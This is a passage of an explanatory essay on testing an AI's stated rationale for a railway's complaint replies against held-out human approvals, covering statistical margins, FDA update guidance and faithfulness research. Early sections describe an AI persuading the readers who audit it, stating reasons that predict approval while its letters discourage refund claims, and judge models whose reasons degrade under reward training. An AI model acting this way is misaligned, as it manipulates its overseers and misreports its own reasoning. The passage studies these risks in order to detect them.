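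These experiments show that an AI can move people's judgements, but nobody in them was judging replies or checking an AI's work, so the effect on a panel of readers could be larger or smaller. Hackenburg and colleagues mention that an AI could use persuasion on the people who audit it.

The railway might let its readers question the AI before they mark each letter. The AI would then gain by arguing for whatever verdict its rationale predicts. If it changed 16 of the 112 marks that the rationale gets wrong, and none of the others, held-out agreement would rise from 72% to 76%. Agreement would be 76% again with a new panel that also talked to the AI, and would return to 72% only with readers who had never talked to it.

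The simplest remedy is to record the readers' judgements before they see any of the AI's arguments. If they have already seen some, the railway could recruit other readers or wait for the effect to fade. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people again five to ten months later, the AI's effect on their attitudes had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9.

Neither remedy works if the AI also writes the letters, because readers have to read a letter to judge it. If a letter convinces them that the wet seat is now dry, they will approve it whether or not anyone has repaired the seat. The readers then need information that the AI doesn't control, such as the repair record.

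### Reasons that predict approval but not conduct

If the AI's rationale passes with new readers whom the AI has never influenced, the railway can conclude that the rationale describes how the readers judge replies. If the same AI also writes the company's letters, the test doesn't show that it writes them for the reason it stated, because the score depends only on the rationale's predictions and the readers' marks. An AI could state that a good reply admits the fault and then write letters that discourage people from claiming refunds, without affecting its score.

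People can do this too. It is a particular concern with AI because developers can train a model by rewarding it for stating reasons that predict approval and separately rewarding it for something else in its letters. The stated reason can then develop independently of the operative reason, the one that guides its conduct.

*Faithfulness* is the usual term for how accurately an explanation reflects the process behind a model's output. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) contrasts faithfulness with plausibility, since an explanation can be fluent and persuasive and still leave out what influenced the model. Researchers can't observe that process directly, so they rely on indirect measures, which can lead to different conclusions about the same model.

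Some of the clearest evidence comes from language models that judge other models' replies. Such a judge compares two replies, writes down its reasons and gives a verdict. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, took a dataset in which human experts had explained their preferences, split each explanation into separate points, and measured what share of those points the judge's reasons matched.

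Before training, the model matched 25.1% of the experts' points. After training with a reward that depended only on giving the same verdict as the experts, it matched 21.1%. On a separate set of creative writing, the share fell from 23.9% to 16.8%. The model's reasons also became emptier, with the share that praised one reply without comparing it with the other rising from 18% to 62%.

Another copy was trained with a reward for both the verdict and the reasons, and its share of matching points rose to 37.2%. During training, the two copies earned almost the same reward for their verdicts. Checking only verdicts, as a held-out test of approvals does, could not have revealed that one copy's reasons were getting worse.

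Wang and colleagues call this "deceptive alignment", which usually means that an AI hides its aims. Shortcuts explain their results well enough, and the experiments don't show hidden aims. Rewarding the reasons raised the share by only 1.4 points on creative writing, compared with 12 points elsewhere. Much of the larger gain may therefore have been specific to the kind of explanation the model trained on.

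A more basic limitation is that a model's stated reasons can match people's without determining its verdicts. The researchers briefly report that when they rewarded the reasons alone, the model gave verdicts that were inconsistent with its own reasoning. It had learned to produce the reasons people give without acting on them, which is a small example of the railway's problem.

*R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) measured what share of correct verdicts rested on the wrong reasons. On the same experts' dataset, the share ranged from 5.6% for Google's Gemini 3 Pro to 59% for a specialised judge called RRM-32B. Gemini 3 Pro's low figure deserves little weight, because that model also prepared the reference reasons and did the grading. Training on verdicts alone raised the share from 40.0% to 46.9% in a larger model but lowered it slightly, from 45.8% to 44.6%, in a smaller one.

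Lai and colleagues also used two judges of nearly equal accuracy, 74.1% and 74.7%, to train another language model. The trained model kept improving with the first judge, but with the second, RRM-32B, its reward kept rising while its performance on other tests collapsed. A comparison of two judges can't establish that judging for the wrong reasons caused the collapse, but it does show that judges with similar agreement with human labels can have very different effects when used to train another AI.

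### Testing the stated reason against the AI

A good reply to these worries is that a reason has to be informative to predict anything. A rationale that passes the test with new readers must contain something true about them, and if we also require it to predict what the AI will do, it must contain something true about the AI too.

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, tested explanations in this way. A model answers a question, such as whether a patient has heart disease, and explains its answer. A second model then predicts how the first will answer a slightly different question, once without seeing the explanation and once with it. The measure is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers,

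(accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without).

If the predictor is right 70% of the time without the explanation and 80% with it, the explanation reduces the predictor's error rate by 0.10 / 0.30, or 33%. Across 18 models and 7,000 pairs of questions, the explanations reduced it by between 11% and 37%. They also helped more than explanations from other models that had given the same answer, even when the other models were stronger. This suggests that models have some knowledge of their own reasons that an observer lacks.

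Between 5% and 15% of the explanations were so misleading that all five predictors got the next answer wrong. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a vehicle kill four men and swerving it into four women. It did not swerve, and said it was following a principle of taking no active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it swerved.

Such failures aren't necessarily attempts to hide a bias. When the models predicted people's incomes, misleading explanations were more common if the person's education or occupation changed between the two questions, but not if their sex or race did. Mayne and colleagues think the models mostly struggled to describe how they used the most relevant facts.

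The models in that study were explaining individual answers, and the researchers had not rewarded them for passing the test. The results may be worse for an AI with something to gain from a good explanation. Other work is less encouraging. Rastogi (2026), in *Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?*, asked small models to name a fact missing from a rejected candidate's profile, then added that fact and asked them to choose again. In one group of three models, this changed the choice more often than adding an irrelevant sentence did, but a second group showed no significant difference. About a third of the specific complaints were false because the profile already contained the fact.

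How researchers ask also affects the result. *Mind the Gap* (2026) compares the values that models endorse in the abstract with their choices in concrete scenarios. The two match much better when the models are allowed to say they have no preference while stating their values. When they are also allowed to say this in the scenarios, many consistently do, and the match almost disappears. In *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026), researchers made twenty models carry out the tasks they chose, so that the choices had consequences. For the same reason, the railway should check the letters its AI actually sends rather than its answers about what it would send.

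The railway could take 400 new complaints and use the AI's rationale to predict which of two draft letters the AI will send in reply to each. If the predictions are right 95% of the time, Hoeffding's margin implies that the AI departs from its stated reason in at most about 12% of similar cases. Whatever actually guides the AI must then give nearly the same results as its stated reason. An AI trained on this test could pass by stating its reasons more accurately or by following them more closely, and the railway would welcome either.

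The remaining cases could still be the ones that matter most. If 2% of complaints involve refunds of more than £100, a sample of 400 will contain about eight of them. The AI could ignore its rationale in all eight and still score 98%. The railway would have to collect many more complaints of that kind and test them separately, without giving the AI any sign of which letters are part of a test.

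## How many human judgements a sequence of tests needs

Collecting approvals takes a lot of readers' time, so anyone who plans to revise a rationale needs to know how many to collect and which of them to keep unseen. At 95% confidence and a margin of 5 points, 20 successive tests need between about 740 approvals, if only the last rationale needs a reliable score, and about 26,700, if every test uses new ones.

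### Three sets for three jobs

Social scientists who label texts with a language model have the same problem, except that they revise a prompt instead of a rationale. Fang, Garcia Bernardo and van Kesteren (2026), in *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation*, recommend dividing the human labels into three sets:

1. Explore. The researcher reads the errors in 10–20% of the labels and revises the prompt as often as they like. Overfitting does no harm here.
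2. Select. The researcher compares a fixed list of candidate prompts on another 40–60% of the labels and picks the best. After seeing these results, nobody changes a prompt.
3. Evaluate. The researcher tests the chosen prompt once on the other 20–30% and reports that score.

In their own example, which used a prompt to judge how specific students' study goals were, agreement rose from 0.222 to 0.894 (0 is chance and 1 is perfect) after they read the disagreements and rewrote the prompt. Such work belongs on the exploration set, because scores tend to be too high on examples the researcher has been reading.

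If the railway's 400 approvals were divided into sets of 80, 200 and 120, the score on the final set of 120 would have a margin of error of 12 points. Reducing that margin to 5 points would take ln(40) / (2 × 0.05²) = 738 approvals in the final set, or about 2,460 in all if that set is 30% of the total.

These percentages are only a rule of thumb. The selection set can be smaller, because picking the better of two wordings takes fewer approvals than measuring either one's agreement. If two wordings disagree about 10% of replies and the better one is right on 65% of those, its true agreement is 3 points higher. With 200 approvals, it will score higher about nine times in ten.

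### What 20 tests cost

The three-way split gives a reliable score for one rationale. To get reliable scores for several from the same set, the railway can use the earlier correction for M possible rationales. Solved for the number of approvals, with a margin of t and an accepted chance of error δ, it becomes

n = ln(2M/δ) / (2t²).

| Method for 20 tests | Approvals for ±5 points | Approvals for ±10 points | Rationales with a reliable score |
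|---|---|---|---|
| A new set for each test | 26,700 | 6,700 | All 20 |
| One set, "better than the best so far?", at most 7 improvements | 3,170 | 790 | Each new best |
| The same, with no limit on improvements | 3,370 | 840 | All 20 |
| One set, pass or fail, stopping at the first pass | 1,340 | 330 | All that were tested |
| One final test | 740 | 180 | The last |

With a new set for each test, every set gets a twentieth of the 5% chance of error. That takes ln(800) / 0.005 = 1,337 approvals per test, or 26,740 in all. The writer may then see every score and read every failure, because the next test uses approvals that have not influenced anything. Used sets can join the exploration set.

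The second method is the one-bit scheme that Bertran and colleagues tested. If the program allows seven improvements in 20 tests, C(19, 6) = 27,132 different series of answers could lead to the seventh. Each improvement gets a seventh of the 5%, so the railway needs ln(2 × 27,132 × 7 / 0.05) / 0.005 = 3,169 approvals. This guarantee covers only the rationales that became the best so far. The first answer is always yes, so 20 tests can involve at most 2¹⁹ = 524,288 different rationales, however many improvements there are. Covering them all takes 3,372 approvals, only 203 more.

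Pass-or-fail answers require fewer approvals if the railway can decide in advance what score would be good enough. Nakkiran and Błasiok point out that someone who hears only "fail" until the first success could have written the same list of hypotheses beforehand, by pretending that each one had failed. Only 20 rationales are then possible, and 1,337 approvals are enough to test them all. But the writer never learns whether a wording came close, and all 20 may fail.

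All the one-set methods require the program to keep the scores and the failed replies secret until the last test. Until then, the writer can learn only from failures in the exploration set.

### Approving updates to medical software

Makers of medical AI want to update their models as new data arrive, but patient records with reliable labels are scarce. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA)'s *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) explains how a manufacturer can get the agency to authorise future changes in advance, along with the tests each change must pass. In the December 2024 version of the guidance, the FDA asks manufacturers who plan to reuse test data how they will avoid learning too much about it.

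*Sequential algorithmic modification with test data reuse* (Feng, Pennello and colleagues, 2022) describes a program that reuses test data to check updates to an algorithm and reports only whether it has approved each one. The program limits the chance of ever approving an unacceptable update to, for example, 10%. The usual correction divides this 10% among all the updates that any series of answers could lead to. Feng and colleagues instead let an approved update pass its share on to later tests. Roughly, this is safe because the limit applies to the chance of *at least one* wrong approval. A correct approval uses up none of that chance, and after a wrong one, further errors don't change whether there has been at least one.

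They first simulated a developer who tried to overfit a test set of 100 cases with 50 updates, all worse than the original model. A naive program that tested each update at the 10% level approved at least one 75% of the time. They measured performance as the probability that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. By the end, the naive program had reported a gain of at least 0.02, although performance had fallen by 0.025 on average. The corrected methods kept the error rate to 10%.

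In a second simulation, with 800 cases and 15 tests, most updates were real improvements. The usual correction approved 2 updates on average, and passing on the shares raised this to 4.5. Two versions that also allowed for the similarity between updates approved 5 and 5.5. With records from 500 intensive-care admissions, the methods ranked in the same order but the differences were smaller.

For the railway, passing on shares would help only if most revisions were real improvements, because a wording that fails has no share to pass on. The standard is also different here, since a new wording has to beat the original, which is easier to establish than a score to within 5 points. Suppose a new wording changes 10% of the predictions and is right on three-quarters of those, a gain of 5 points. A single test at the 5% level would detect this gain four times in five with about 240 approvals.

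### Splitting by reader and by incident

If one reader's marks are spread over all three sets, an exception for that reader's dislike of "Thank you for getting in touch" will raise the score on each set and look like a real improvement even in the final test. Similarly, if thirty customers complained about one broken-down train, a clause about that train could do well on every set and never apply again.

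The railway should therefore keep all of a reader's marks in the same set, and do the same with all the letters about one incident. In *Learning, Potential, and Retention*, Burgon, Sahiner and colleagues (2026) similarly kept all of each patient's images in the same set. The FDA also recommends that test data generally come from different sites than the training data.

Several marks from one reader also give less information than the same number from different readers. If each reader marks m replies, and ρ is the correlation between the rationale's successes on two replies marked by the same reader, the sample has to be roughly 1 + (m − 1)ρ times as large. With ten marks per reader and a correlation of 0.05, a test that needed 740 approvals needs about 1,070. Nobody knows ρ in advance, so the safest choice for the final set is one mark per reader. The exploration and selection sets can use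 many marks from a few people, since the final guarantee doesn't depend on those sets.

If the railway asks the same readers about new letters, it learns only whether the rationale fits those readers. To learn whether the rationale fits other people recruited in the same way, the railway needs new readers as well as new letters. The original readers are still useful for marking some of their old letters again, which shows how often they contradict themselves and therefore how high any rationale could score.

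### A plan for the railway

Suppose the railway can collect 1,340 new approvals, the size of one of the twenty new sets in the table. The old 400 approvals have already influenced several wordings, so they join the exploration set, where the writer can read every failure. The selection set gets 600 of the new approvals, ten each from 60 readers. The other 740 form the final set and come from 740 different readers.

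Before the first test, the railway writes down:

- the first wording, the executor's exact version and instructions, and the 70% baseline from always predicting approval;
- the limit of 20 tests, and the rule that a new wording must get at least 12 more replies right than the best so far;
- the result that will count as success, which is a final score above 75%, so that the rationale would still beat the baseline if its true agreement were 5 points lower.

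Fang and colleagues also recommend setting a target in advance, partly because it tells the researcher when to stop revising.

A program holds the selection set and answers only yes or no. The 12-reply rule removes most lucky gains. A new wording that changes 45 predictions but is no better than the old one has about a 4% chance of passing, while one that is right on 70% of those 45 has a more than 80% chance. A selection set of 600 would guarantee the score only to within 12 points, so the railway uses it to choose the wording and takes the score from the final set.

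The writer logs every test, with the date, the full wording, the reason for the change, the executor's version and the answer. The writer also logs reruns and changes to the executor's instructions, because these are queries too. The FDA's non-binding guidance similarly recommends that manufacturers commit to recording a failed test and leaving out the change, unless they can show that the failure had nothing to do with the plan. The railway could make the same exception for an executor that crashed halfway through.

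The writer stops after 20 tests, or sooner if five wordings in a row fail. Stopping early can't bias the final score, because the decision to stop doesn't depend on the final set. The railway then opens the final set and tests the first and last wordings on it.

| | Selection set (600) | Final set (740) |
|---|---|---|
| First wording right | 432 (72%) | 540 (73%) |
| Last wording right | 486 (81%) | 570 (77%) |
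| Only the last wording right | 87 | 89 |
| Only the first wording right | 33 | 59 |

The last wording scores 77%, which is above the target. The railway can claim a true agreement between 72% and 82%, or between about 73% and 81% with Bertran and colleagues' tighter formula. If the score had been 74%, the writer could not have tested a revised wording on the same set. The 740 approvals would have joined the exploration set, and another attempt would have needed 740 more.

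### Did the score fall by more than chance?

The last wording's score fell from 81% on the selection set to 77% on the final set. As with the re-collected test sets, the first wording is the baseline, because overfitting can't have affected its score. The last wording scored 9.0 points higher than the first on the selection set but only 4.1 points higher on the final set.

To test whether the lead shrank by more than chance, let n be the number of replies in a set, a the number that only the last wording gets right, and b the number that only the first gets right. The lead is (a − b)/n, and its standard error is about √(a + b)/n. The standard error is √120/600, or 1.8 points, for the selection set and √148/740, or 1.6 points, for the final set. The standard error of the difference between the two leads is √(1.8² + 1.6²), or about 2.5 points.

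The lead shrank by 4.9 points, which is two standard errors. Without overfitting, it would shrink this much only about 2% of the time, so part of the 9-point lead was probably luck. The 95% interval for that part is about 0 to 10 points. With only 400 approvals in each set and the same rate of disagreement, this test would miss 5 points of overfitting about half the time.

### When opinions change between collections

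Suppose the railway collects another final set next year, after a winter of cancelled trains has made readers less forgiving. A revised wording scores 75% on it, compared with this year's 77%. Burgon and colleagues, who work at the FDA, divide such a change into two parts:

- *learning* is the new version's score on the new data, minus the old version's score on the same data;
- *potential* is the old version's score on the old data, minus its score on the new data.

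If this year's wording scores 70% on next year's approvals, potential is 7 points and learning is 5. The revision helped, even though the reported score fell by 2 points. A reported score can also make a revision look more helpful than it was. In one of Burgon and colleagues' simulations, a model scored best when the new test data were easiest for the previous version, so they attribute that score more to the data than to the update.

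The old score has to come from a final set that the railway used only once. If it came from a selection set, some of the 7 points would be due to overfitting. To find out whether the readers or the letters changed, the railway could ask next year's readers to mark a random 200 of this year's letters. If this year's wording does as badly on those as on the new letters, the readers' standards have probably changed.

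### Letters chosen because they are hard

The FDA also asks manufacturers which challenging cases they will test. The railway might suspect that its rationale fails on complaints about large refunds, which make up 2% of its post. A final set of 740 would contain about 15 of them, so the railway could collect another 50. If the rationale were right on only 20 of those 50, that would be clear evidence of a fault.

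The resulting 40% doesn't estimate true overall agreement. Adding these letters to the final set would lower the score from 77.0% to 74.7%, but only because the railway went looking for them. If the railway drew the 50 at random from all complaints about large refunds, it can weight them by their real share of letters, which is 2%. With 78% agreement on all other letters, the overall estimate is 0.02 × 40% + 0.98 × 78%, or 77.2%. Letters that someone invented to defeat the rationale have no real share to weight them by.

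Comparing two wordings on hard cases can also be unfair. If the railway collects 50 replies that the current wording got wrong, that wording scores 0 on them, while a rival that guesses at random gets about 25 right. The rival could still be much worse on ordinary letters. The writer should therefore use hard cases for exploration. To check whether a new clause has fixed the problem with refunds, the railway can collect a second batch of refund complaints, keep it from the writer, and report the result separately from the final score.
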